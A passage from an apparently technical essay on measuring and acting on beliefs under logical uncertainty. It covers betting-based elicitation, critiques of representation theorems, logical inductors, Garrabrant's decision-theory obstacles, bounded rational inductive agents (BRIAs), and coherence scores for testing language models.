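A variant of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure from economics deals with most of these difficulties when the sentence will be settled by a known date. Suppose the sentence is "the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1". The chooser names a number *q* between 0 and 1, and a device then draws a number *r* at random from the same range. If *r* is below *q*, she gets a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Otherwise she gets a lottery ticket that wins $1 with probability *r*.

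If she gives the sentence a probability *p*, her overall chance of winning the dollar is

*pq* + (1 − *q*²)/2.

The first term covers the draws below *q*, and the second adds up the lottery's chances for the draws above it. The total rises until *q* reaches *p* and then falls, so she does best to name *p*. At *p* = 0.10 her chance is 50.5% if she names 0.10 and 50% if she names 0.20. The only possible results are $1 and nothing, so it doesn't matter how she values other sums. She also learns nothing about the digit from the terms of the offer, because she names *q* before the device draws *r*.

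An inductor whose rule maximises its chance of the dollar would name *q* = *P*ₙ(*A*) if it prices the lottery correctly. If it valued a 10% lottery ticket at 11 cents, *q* would be off by about 0.01. We could rerun day *n* with other sentences and collect as many of that day's prices as we liked, but, as the previous section explained, no finite collection could show that the prices belong to a logical inductor.

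People would be harder to measure. Naming a number that is wrong by *e* lowers the chance of winning by only *e*²/2, so an error of ten percentage points costs half a cent on a $1 prize. Raising the prize to $1,000 makes the error cost $5, but it also gives the chooser more reason to work out the digit before she answers. If she knows the digit, she names 1 or 0, and her chance of winning, averaged over the two cases, is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Computing the digit is worth 4.5 cents on a $1 prize and $45 on a $1,000 prize. A larger prize therefore makes her more likely to change the belief that the experimenter wanted to measure. A logical inductor would not respond this way, because it does not "think about what to think about", which Garrabrant and colleagues list among the algorithm's drawbacks.

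### Whether choices can show what an agent believes

Some philosophers would doubt that these measurements reveal what an agent believes, even if they all succeeded. *Rejecting Representationalism*, a draft of Meacham and Weisberg's 2011 paper *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compares the agent of a representation theorem to a bank machine. We can represent the machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. Similarly, a theorem shows that an agent's preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximiser, but not that the agent is one. If Sherlock Holmes kept all his preferences but swapped his beliefs and values for Moriarty's, the theorem would describe him exactly as before.

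We can infer an agent's beliefs from the theorem only if the probabilities in the representation are the agent's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise fails both as a psychological claim and as a definition. The psychological claim has little support. For example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, which is hard to reconcile with any sensible assignment of utilities to money. If we instead define degrees of belief as whatever probabilities the theorem delivers, we have no reason to think they are what we ordinarily mean by beliefs, and "maximise expected utility" becomes a rule that everyone to whom it applies obeys by definition.

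Lipman would answer that he describes an agent only "as if" she held certain beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg think that a theorem read this way cannot show how people ought to reason. Saying that her preferences should look like those of an expected utility maximiser amounts to saying that they should satisfy the axioms, which the argument already assumed. This objection is weaker against Lipman, who uses his theorem to characterise a class of preferences.

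Their objection to David Christensen bears directly on the day-*n* ranking. Christensen proposes the norm that anyone more confident of *B* than of *A* ought to prefer having a prize depend on *B*, which is the rule we applied to prices. He hoped that this norm, together with the usual axioms, would force degrees of belief to be probabilities. But if the probability *p* fits the agent's preferences, we can replace it everywhere with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2. The new numbers start at −1 and have no upper limit, and a probability of one half becomes 0. They put every pair of sentences in the same order, so they satisfy the norm equally well, but they break all the laws of probability.

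Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, had already stressed that the same preferences allow degrees of belief that are not probabilities, unless we simply assume expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg attribute to him the view that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those shared by every representation that fits her preferences. There is then a fact about whether she thinks *A* likelier than *B*, but not about how much likelier. They reply that the amounts help to explain behavior that the order alone can't. Someone choosing whether a prize should depend on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien need not stop to think, but might hesitate if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the gap in confidence helps to explain the difference. The amounts also matter in Lipman's example, since working out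 the digit is worth $10 only if the chance of an empty box is 10%.

However, a sufficiently rich order can represent amounts of confidence. Suppose an agent thinks all ten values of a certain remote digit are equally likely, and she is as confident of *A* as she is that the digit is 0, 1 or 2. It is hard to see what more we could mean by saying that she is 30% confident of *A*. Neth gives a theorem along these lines, which constructs a unique probability from an agent's comparisons, and suggests that the comparisons are psychologically real and the numbers are a way of talking about them.

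The theorem also makes much weaker demands on the agent. Neth describes a study by Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) with two lotteries. The first gives a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second gives a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. The first is at least as likely as the second to reach any given sum, but most subjects chose the second. They presumably still had some idea of the chances. Neth's theorem covers people who make such choices and people who find most options incomparable. Elliott's earlier theorem for frequently irrational agents has a similar purpose.

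These theorems answer the complaint that people's preferences violate the axioms, but the bank machine is still a problem, since an agent can satisfy a weaker set of axioms without having the beliefs the theorem attributes to it. Neth's theorem also doesn't help with logical uncertainty. It relaxes Savage's requirements on preferences, but it assigns probabilities to sets of states and so keeps his assumption of logical omniscience.

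### Starting from the numbers

Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* defends the naive order of explanation, in which an agent's probabilities and utilities determine which preferences she ought to have. It starts with a few cases in which one act is plainly better than another, adds cases in which the agent should be indifferent, and combines them. If she should prefer *f* to *g* and be indifferent between *g* and *h*, then she should prefer *f* to *h*. Easwaran proves that the resulting preferences never contradict one another, which a representation theorem has to assume. He also wants probabilities to be judged by how well they match the truth, not by their usefulness in choosing. This approach suits a logical inductor well, whose prices exist before anyone makes a choice.

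The inductor's prices fit less well with dominance, the starting point of Easwaran's approach. On the usual understanding, one act dominates another if it does better in every state. Suppose again that the digit is not 1, so that Lipman's box holds $200 in every consistent state, and that the agent can take $190 in cash instead. The box dominates the cash, but an inductor that prices "the digit is 1" at 10 cents values the box at only $180, so its prices favor the cash. Before we could build preferences on the inductor's prices in Easwaran's way, we would need a notion of dominance that did not assume knowledge of the digit.

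The prices do avoid some of Meacham and Weisberg's objections. We don't have to infer them from preferences, because the program computes them and we can read them directly. Defining the inductor's degrees of belief as its prices also doesn't make the criterion empty, because a program can have prices that fail to meet it.

The criterion also distinguishes between sets of prices that rank all $1 tickets in the same order. For example, squaring every price leaves the order of the tickets unchanged on each day. But if the deductive process never settles a sentence *A*, and both *A* and its negation cost about 50 cents in the long run, their squared prices are about 25 cents each. A trader can then buy one share of each every day for about 50 cents in total and hold a pair that is certain to be worth $1. The squared prices are exploitable, so they do not form a logical inductor.

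This settles which numbers can be prices but not which are beliefs. A program could store the squares of the original prices and take the square root whenever it has to buy, sell or choose. It would behave exactly like a program that stores the original prices, and no trader could profit from the squares, because the program never trades at them. In the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks when two representations like these describe different psychologies and when they are two notations for the same one. It seems natural to say that the two programs have the same beliefs and write them down differently. If we say that, we are identifying their beliefs by how the programs use the numbers rather than by what is in memory, so their choices are again relevant to what they believe.

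Pricing sentences also avoids a difficulty with modelling an imperfect reasoner by spreading probability over impossible worlds. Elliott, in *Impossible worlds and partial belief* (2017), supposes that there is a world for every set of sentences, however contradictory, that contains at least one of each sentence and its negation. A proposition is a set of worlds, and a probability that covers a proposition must also cover its complement. The complement of the proposition expressed by a sentence *S* is the set of worlds where *S* is not true. No sentence expresses this set, because it excludes the world where all sentences are true, and every sentence is true in that world. So at least half of the propositions the agent has degrees of belief about are inexpressible. A logical inductor has a price for "not *S*", which is another sentence, but needs none for the set of worlds where *S* is not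 true.

A person has no stored prices to inspect, but we can observe what she will stake on a digit of π today, measured against other digits she knows as little about. The number we get is only as reliable as our assumption that she chooses the bet she thinks likelier to win.

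## From beliefs to choices

The previous section described a theorist trying to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. An agent that has to act faces the reverse problem of choosing based on its beliefs, and neither a representation theorem nor a logical inductor solves it.

A representation theorem takes preferences as given, so an agent cannot use it to form them. At most, the agent can use it to find a conflict among its preferences, such as a cycle, but not to decide which preference to give up. Lipman intends his theorem only as a description of whatever the agent manages to do, so someone choosing between $100 and the box cannot use it to decide which to take.

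A logical inductor has prices before anyone makes a choice, but no rule for acting on them. The natural rule is to maximise expected utility at those prices. This works for tickets on digits of π, since the digits are the same whoever buys the tickets. Problems arise when an agent uses the prices to predict the results of its own actions.

### Estimates for actions never taken

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) describes an agent that each day takes either a 5, for a utility of 0.5, or a 10, for a utility of 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility given each choice, then takes the one with the higher estimate. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors the agent ends up taking the 5 forever, although we would expect it to learn to take the 10.

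In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets, which are refunded if their condition doesn't come true. The trader pushes the estimate for taking the 5 to about 0.5, which is correct, and the estimate for taking the 10 to about 0, which is wrong. The agent compares the two and takes the 5, so the bets about the 10 are refunded. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The other traders have too little money to move the estimates much.

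These estimates can be wrong even when the prices behind them are nearly right. The estimate for the 10 is, in effect, the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets utility 1" divided by the price of "the agent takes the 10". The agent always gets utility 1 when it takes the 10, so an inductor must learn to price the two sentences alike. Suppose the first costs 0.001 cents and the second 0.01 cents. These prices are almost the same, but their ratio is 0.1 when it should be 1. The logical induction criterion forces the gap between the prices to shrink, but it hardly restricts their ratio once both are close to zero.

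Garrabrant proves only that some logical inductors lead an agent to choose the 5 over the 10. The outcome depends on which traders start with the money, which the logical induction criterion does not specify. An observer who saw only the choices would infer that the agent prefers the 5, although the utility function in its program ranks the 10 higher.

Sam Eisenstat, in a comment under the post, suggests a fix for this particular problem. If the inductor's prices are always consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and every proven sentence costs $1, the two sentences above have the same price once someone has proved that taking the 10 yields utility 1. Their ratio is then 1, however small the prices are. Eisenstat adds that the example is only an illustration. The harder cases are those where the agent cannot prove what an action would yield and must generalise from experience,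 because it has no experience of actions it never takes.

### Forced exploration

The agent can get that experience by occasionally trying every option. In Garrabrant's version, the agent checks the inductor's probabilities before comparing the options. If the inductor gives less than a small probability ε, say 1%, to the agent taking the 10, the agent takes it, and the same rule applies to the 5. The inductor then cannot become certain that the agent will avoid the 10, because the agent would respond by taking it. Each exploration settles some of the conditional bets, so a trader who keeps betting that the 10 is worthless loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the 10 on all but about 1% of days.

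Exploring at a fixed rate can do great harm. If an agent tries a disastrous option 1% of the time, it will choose that option about 100 times in 10,000 decisions.

Garrabrant thinks a second problem is worse. An agent may take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and the consequences can differ, especially if they depend on whether someone saw the action coming. He changes the utility to

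(*A* + 100 × *p*)/1000,

where *A* is the number the agent takes and *p* is the inductor's own price for "the agent takes the 5". Let a point be a thousandth of a unit of utility. An agent that reliably takes the 5 earns 5 + 100 = 105 points, and one that reliably takes the 10 earns 10.

The exploring agent learns to take the 10. The inductor cannot predict which days the agent will explore, so *p* is the same whichever number the agent then takes. Taking the 10 earns 10 + 100*p* points and taking the 5 earns 5 + 100*p*, so the 10 always looks better by 5 points. As the agent settles on the 10, *p* falls to about 1% and the agent's earnings fall to about 11 points.

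This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor gives a large prize to people it expects to turn down a small one. Garrabrant counts the missing 94 points as a failure, though some philosophers would defend the agent on the grounds that its choice has no effect on *p*. He expects the same failure in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Exploratory defections are random, so the opponent cannot match them and they score well. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it.

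### Choosing before knowing

Garrabrant's other obstacle involves a fact that the agent knows and a predictor does not. Each day a bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees the bit and takes either 5 or 10 points. If the bit is 1, the agent also earns up to 100 points, in proportion to how confident a very powerful predictor is that the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0.

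Always taking the 10 earns 10 points a day. Taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 earns 5 points on half the days and 110 on the others, an average of 57.5. An agent that maximises expected utility after seeing the bit always takes the 10, because the prediction earns it nothing when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can no longer change what it would have done had the bit been 0. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player whose bets depend only on her cards reveals them to her opponents.

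An agent that had not yet seen the bit would want to commit to the better policy. A Bayesian agent can get the same result without a commitment by choosing a whole policy using the probabilities it held before it saw anything. This approach is called updateless decision theory. A logical inductor has no such starting point for facts about computations, because its later prices do not follow from its early ones by updating.

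*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that one proposed starting point fails because it makes the agent uncertain about which logical theory is true, but the agent needed to go back to being uncertain about the output of particular computations. The post series *UDT1.01* tries to adapt updateless decision theory to an agent with more limited computing power, and includes an algorithm. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when an agent would keep its way of deciding over time, and sketches basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory.

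### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the first obstacle by making no use of the rewards that unchosen options would have produced. In each round *t* the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate *e*ₜ of that reward. A hypothesis is a rule that likewise recommends an option in each round and estimates its reward. The theory takes a set of hypotheses as given, usually all those a computer can evaluate within a certain time limit.

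The first requirement is that the agent does not overestimate in the long run. For any positive margin, the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over the first *T* rounds must eventually fall below that margin and stay below it as *T* grows.

The second requirement is coverage of the hypotheses. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if it promises more than the agent's estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to choose the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over the tests so far. The agent covers a hypothesis if the agent rejects it only finitely often, or if its record, looked at only in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, goes to minus infinity. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set.

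Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the promises are necessary. Suppose rounds alternate between a choice of 0.1 or 0.4 and a choice of 0.6 or 0.9, and the agent receives the number it chooses. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above one half, or the largest number if none is above one half. An agent that happened to test the first policy only in the low rounds and the second only in the high rounds would see averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefer the worse policy. With promises, the first policy can promise 0.4 in the low rounds and 0.9 in the high ones. These promises hold in whichever rounds the agent tests the policy, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

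### A digit of π against a sure 0.6

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and choose that reward if the digit is 1, but the computation is probably beyond any computer. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, it is worth 0.5 on average, and the sensible choice is the sure 0.6.

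The BRIA criterion yields this answer only for a long series of such choices. Suppose the agent chooses in round *t* between the 2*ᵗ*th binary digit and 0.6. The requirement not to overestimate doesn't by itself rule out betting on the digit every time, since the agent could always estimate 0.5. But a hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises 0.6 has a record of exactly zero however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6, and because it does not overestimate, its average reward must reach 0.6 too. If it bets on the digit in a fraction *f* of rounds, it averages 0.6 − 0.1*f*, so *f* must go to zero.

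If the sure option pays 0.4 instead, the relevant hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49. It gains about 0.01 per test, so its record grows and the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. Betting on the digit in a fraction *f* of rounds earns 0.4 + 0.1*f* on average, so *f* must be at least 0.9 for the average to reach 0.49. A promise of 0.499 raises this minimum to 0.99, and promises closer to 0.5 push it towards 1.

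Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 1, which is more than the digit yields on average. In the game with the sure 0.6, the agent has to keep rejecting this hypothesis, and it must keep testing it to justify doing so. The tests can become rarer and rarer. If the agent tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes ten tests in the first 1,000 rounds. Each test loses 0.1 on average, which comes to 0.001 per round over those 1,000 rounds. With a fixed exploration rate, the average loss per round would never shrink.

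The standard is higher for an agent whose hypotheses can compute the digits. Such a hypothesis could recommend the digit when it is 1 and the sure 0.6 otherwise. Its promised rewards would always be achieved and would average 0.8, and a BRIA covering it would have to do as well.

Their Theorem 4 generalises the example to options whose rewards are random, in the sense that no efficient rule can pick out in advance rounds where the average reward differs from the average of the known means. If one such option is always available, a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The rewards must be unpredictable to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, because otherwise the agent could schedule its tests for unlucky rounds.

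### The auction

To prove that BRIAs exist (Theorem 1), Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that holds an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids the smaller of its promise and its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

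The hypotheses also receive an allowance. In one version, the *i*th hypothesis on the list gets 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*, once *n* is greater than *i*. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the allowances in round *n* add up to less than 1.65/*n*, which shrinks to zero.

In the game with the sure 0.6, let the honest hypothesis come first on the list and the boastful one second. The honest one bids 0.6, receives 0.6 and breaks even. If the boastful one has saved 0.7, it bids all of it and wins. If the digit is 0, it loses everything. If the digit is 1, it has 1 to bid in the next round, and it keeps bidding everything until a 0 comes up. It then has only its allowance to rebuild from, so the tests become rarer but never stop. If it loses everything in round 100, it cannot outbid 0.6 again until about round 1,100, and if it loses everything again then, not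 until about round 12,000.

Wealth never falls below zero, so total bids cannot exceed total rewards by more than the total allowances. Over the first 1,000 rounds the allowances total at most 12.4, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.012 per round on average. Coverage also follows from the accounting. A hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must lack the wealth to bid its promise, so its wealth is below 1. Its total allowance grows without limit, so its total losses in the rounds it won must also grow without limit. Those rounds are its tests, and because it never bid more than it promised, its record in them is at least as bad as its losses.

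The auction needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses do, though the extra factor can grow as slowly as we like. Theorem 2 shows that some extra time is unavoidable. Suppose a BRIA ran within the hypotheses' time limit. One of the hypotheses could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent is about to pass over, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, but would reject it whenever the agent had at least two options and estimated less than 1. If this happened infinitely often, the agent would not be a BRIA.

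### An offer that depends on the agent's choice

The Simplified Adversarial Offer has two options. The first pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, always chooses the better option and does not randomise. It then knows what its own program will choose. If it knows that it will choose the first option, it knows that the second is worth 1 and chooses the second. If it knows that it will choose the second, it knows that the second is worth 0 and chooses the first. Either way, it does not do what it knew it would do, so no such agent can exist. Standard theory therefore contradicts itself in this case, whereas the digit of π was only too hard for the theory to be useful.

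A BRIA that faces the offer repeatedly avoids this difficulty. One hypothesis recommends the first option and promises a reward of 1/2, which that option always pays, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 1/2 and earn that much on average. The second option always pays 0, so the agent chooses the first in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. It doesn't need to assign a value to the second option in rounds where it chooses the first.

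By Theorem 3, if some option guarantees at least *L*ₜ in each round *t*, and efficient computations can identify both the option and the amount, then a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of the *L*ₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues read this as protection against schemes for extracting money. If the agent can always decline a bet and keep its money, then in the long run it will do at least as well on average as if it had always declined.

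The theorem also implies that a BRIA will forgo the small prize in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is reliable. In Garrabrant's variant, if the predictor could run the agent's program, taking the 5 would guarantee 105 points and a BRIA would learn to take it. But the predictor he describes is no more powerful than the agent, so the guarantee no longer holds. When the agent tests taking the 5, the predictor might fail to predict it, and the agent might earn little more than 5 points.

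Much of the literature on learning from repeated choices uses a different standard, under which the agent's regret per round must shrink to zero. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. An agent that always takes the first option in the Simplified Adversarial Offer has a regret of 1/2 in every round, since the second would have earned it 1. Independent random choices can remove the regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the first option is worth 1/4 + *p*/2 and the second is worth *p*/4 more, where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses the first. An agent certain to choose the first earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent certain to choose the second has no regret but earns only 1/4, a third as much.

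### Two agents in one game

Theorem 5 is about two BRIAs that play the same game against each other in every round. For example, the game could be a prisoner's dilemma in which both earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, and a lone defector earns 1 while the other earns nothing. Either player can guarantee at least 0.2 by defecting. The theorem implies that two BRIAs can converge to play as close as we like to constant cooperation, or to any other pattern that gives each of them more than 0.2. In every case, both average at least 0.2 in the long run.

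The proof constructs a suitable pair of agents that always estimate 0.5. In 95% of rounds they cooperate and test nothing. In the other 5%, a shared random device picks one player to test either cooperation or defection while its opponent defects. The hypothesis "defect and promise 0.9" therefore earns only 0.2 whenever its agent tests it, so its record falls as the criterion requires.

But the same schedule discredits a good hypothesis. "Cooperate and promise 0.55" would keep its promise in 95% of rounds, yet the agent tests it only in rounds where the opponent defects, and there it earns nothing. The criterion lets the agent choose when to test, and promises correct for biased tests only if the hypothesis can distinguish the test rounds from the others. The theorem shows that such agents can cooperate, but not that they are likely to, since it also permits outcomes in which they average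 0.21 each.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies games played by Bayesian agents that learn from rewards and predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent can learn about its opponents only if its initial beliefs give some probability to what they do, which is hard to ensure when the opponents are also reasoning about the agent. The paper solves a general form of this problem and proposes new solution concepts for games. However, its agents need an idealised oracle and start from a prior that no program can compute, whereas an ordinary computer can run the auction.

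### What the guarantees leave out

All five theorems concern unlimited sequences of rounds, and like the logical induction criterion they allow any behaviour in the first thousand or million rounds. A BRIA need not treat a digit of π as a fair coin the first time it encounters one. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory telling us at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, "cannot exist". They do not prove this, but their own construction shows part of the difficulty. The auction would produce an estimate for a single bet on the conjecture, but the estimate would depend on which hypotheses came first on the list. Lipman's box is also a single choice, so the criterion does not constrain that choice either.

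The criterion is also myopic, because it judges each hypothesis only by the reward in the current round. Suppose the owner of a wood can either fell trees for 0.6, but then get only 0.1 in the next round, or thin them for 0.5 and face the same choice again. Thinning every time averages 0.5 per round. But a hypothesis that recommends felling and promises 0.6 is always accurate, so a BRIA must eventually estimate at least 0.6 whenever it has the choice. It can avoid overestimating only by felling almost every time, which averages 0.35 per round.

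Letting hypotheses bid for plans that last several rounds creates a new problem. Suppose a plan will pay 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a coin toss halfway through, so a sensible hypothesis bids up to 0.6 for it. If a rival may buy the plan from its owner for any higher price, the rival can wait for the toss and offer 0.61 only if the outcome is good. The first owner then either sells for 0.61 or keeps a plan that pays 0.3, an average of about 0.46, and will no longer bid 0.6. But if owners may refuse to sell, hypotheses that were rich at the start can keep better ones out.

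The theory also doesn't overcome Garrabrant's second obstacle. Suppose an agent followed the better policy in his example, taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, for an average of 57.5 points. The hypothesis "take the 10" could promise 10 points when the bit is 0 and 110 when it is 1, and would keep both promises. The agent's estimates would have to match these promises and so average at least 60. The agent would then overestimate by at least 2.5 points a round on average, so no BRIA can follow this policy.

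Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could construct BRIAs from logical inductors by adding randomisation or pseudorandomness. The inductor would supply the estimates and the random choices the tests. The exploration rate would have to fall towards zero, but slowly enough for the tests to continue forever. If the rate were fixed at 1%, an agent that took the digit of π instead of the sure 0.6 in those rounds would average 0.599, while coverage would force its estimate up to 0.6. Even if the conjecture is true, they would rather not make randomising a condition of rationality, although they accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice.

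They also leave open whether a stronger criterion could give BRIAs the coherence that logical inductors have. In each round, a BRIA states only the reward it expects from the option it chooses, so it doesn't need probabilities for sentences. Theorem 3 applies only when a single option in a single round guarantees some reward. A ticket on a sentence in one round and a ticket on its negation in the next are certain to pay $1 in total, but neither ticket alone guarantees anything, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to value the pair at $1.

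## Testing and training language models by the two standards

Theorists designed logical inductors and BRIAs to meet a criterion, but developers usually train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of. We therefore need experiments to find out how far a language model's probabilities and choices meet either standard.

Andrews proposes representation theorems as a source of such experiments and possibly of training signals. His tests are label-free, meaning the tester needs no answer key. For example, a tester can ask a model for the chance of rain in Boston tomorrow and the chance of no rain, and fault it if the two don't add up to 100%, without waiting to see whether it rains.

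Andrews thinks representation theorems offer completeness, which other consistency checks may lack. Because their axioms are both necessary and sufficient for a particular kind of rationality, a model whose answers satisfy them has passed every test of that rationality that anyone could run on the same answers. An ad hoc list of checks might omit the one the model would fail.

Savage's theorem is of little use here because it assumes a ranking of all acts, and some axioms of theorems like it, such as continuity, don't restrict any finite set of choices. Andrews instead uses theorems about finite data. These often require many questions, which limits experiments on people, but a program can easily answer thousands of invented questions.

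### Three scores

De Finetti's theorem supplies a score for probabilities. Let *p* be the model's list of probabilities for some events, and let a bettor choose a stake on each event, positive or negative. The sure-loss score is

*L*(*p*) = the largest profit the bettor can guarantee in every state, with stakes that add up to at most 1 in absolute value.

Stakes are limited because a bettor could otherwise double any profit by doubling the bets. For prices of 0.60 on *A* and 0.50 on not-*A*, the best plan is to sell half a ticket on each. The bettor collects 55 cents and pays out 50 whatever happens, so the score is 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that the score is also the distance to the nearest coherent prices, here 0.55 and 0.45, which each differ from the original price by 0.05. Linear programming finds the score in time polynomial in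 the number of events and states.

The economist Sydney Afriat's theorem provides a way to score preferences. Suppose a shopper has $10. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When the prices are swapped, she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so each choice implies that she prefers the basket she bought. No utility function that favours more food over less can fit both choices. Afriat proved that choices from budgets fit some such utility function exactly when they contain no contradiction of this kind, whether between two baskets or through a longer chain.

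To measure the size of a contradiction, we can count a basket as rejected only if it would have cost less than a fraction *e* of the budget. The critical cost efficiency index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper's index is 0.8 because the rejected baskets cost 80% of her money, and Andrews's penalty is one minus the index, or 0.2. The index can miss a contradiction when a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that this has probability zero when prices are drawn at random.

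A model could have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences among baskets and still fail to combine them when it chooses under uncertainty. Andrews uses a theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015 for this case. Suppose an investor can buy *A* tickets, which pay $1 if *A* happens, and not-*A* tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. In one round, *A* tickets cost 60 cents and not-*A* tickets cost 40 cents, and she spends $48 on 60 *A* tickets and 30 not-*A* tickets. In another round, the prices are swapped, and she spends $108 on 90 *A* tickets and 120 not-*A* tickets.

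She passes Afriat's test, because the second portfolio would have cost $102 in the first round, when she had only $48. But unless she likes risk, she would hold more of the more expensive ticket only if she thought its event at least 1.5 times as likely as the other. Her first choice therefore implies that she gives *A* a probability of at least 60%, and her second that she gives it at most 40%. Echenique and Saito state the exact condition under which a finite set of such choices fits one probability and one utility function that isn't risk-seeking. Andrews's penalty ignores the difference between two holdings once the smaller is at least a certain fraction of the larger. Her contradiction disappears when that fraction is 0.75, the ratio of 90 to 120, so her penalty is 0.25. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model.

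Andrews would assign the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. But he does count a violation that appears when the tester rewords a question.

### A tester who knows the digit

The sure-loss score depends on which states the tester lists. This causes no trouble for the weather in Boston, but on a question of logic the tester, like the bookie, may know a theorem that the model doesn't. If the tester knows that Lipman's digit, the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2, is not 1 and leaves 1 off the list, a model that gives 1 a 10% chance gets a sure-loss score of 0.10.

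A logical inductor that couldn't predict such digits would give roughly 10% to each of the ten possible values. If the model gives 10% to each, a tester who knows the correct value can raise the score to 0.90 by buying the ticket on it, but the score is zero if he knows only that exactly one of the ten is correct.

Andrews mentions logical induction in a footnote as a related test for logical statements, a setting he distinguishes from his own. The difference matters for both of his proposed uses. A tester who knows that the digit isn't 1 has an answer key, so the test is no longer label-free. And for a single sentence that the tester has settled, the score is just the distance between the model's probability and the truth value (0 or 1), which is a bad training signal. Suppose a model's best estimate is 10%. If it reports 10%, its expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If it reports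 0%, its expected penalty is only 0.10, so training would push it towards false certainty. Squaring the distance corrects this, since the expected penalties become 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting 0%. A tester who has the answers should therefore use the squared error, known as the Brier score, and keep the sure-loss score for questions whose answers are unknown.

### Limiting what the tester may use

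A useful test has to hold the model to some logic that it might get wrong. If the test let the model's own answers determine the states, as Piermont and Zuazo-Garin do, any prices for single sentences would fit some set of states, so every model would get a perfect score of zero.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) lets a trader at level *k* combine bets on at most *k* claims, which must be linked by a rule of inference. At level 2, the trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two phrasings of one claim. At level 3, it can bet on a claim, a conditional and the conclusion that follows from them. For any fixed level, a computer can check all such bets in polynomial time. Checking for every possible Dutch book is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

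Limiting how many digits a trader can bet on can hide incoherence. A model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 5% has left half the probability unassigned. A trader who buys a tenth of a $1 ticket on each digit gains 5 cents for certain, but a trader limited to three digits cannot make a sure profit.

Limiting the bets does not by itself solve the problem of the digit, so the tester has to limit the rules of inference too. For Dragonevskiy's trader, a profit is guaranteed if it arises in every world consistent with the chosen rules. If those rules include enough arithmetic to settle the digit, a trader at level 2 can put the whole stake on the sentence about the digit and win.

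Following logical induction, one could instead limit the tester's computing time. The tester could have the same time and tools as the model, and use only relations it proved with them. This resembles Hacking's proposal that the bookie know no more than the agent, but it avoids Eells's objection because two reasoners with equal resources can notice different things, so the tester could still catch a clash that the model had overlooked. If the tester worked out the digit in the time allowed, the model could have done so too, and the tester could fairly criticise an answer of 10%. A model that can run code can compute 10,000 digits of a square root almost at once, while one that must answer immediately can hardly do better than 10%. The verdict would still depend on which relations the tester tried, much as the limits on a logical inductor's losses depend on the order of its traders.

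### Tests of forecasts

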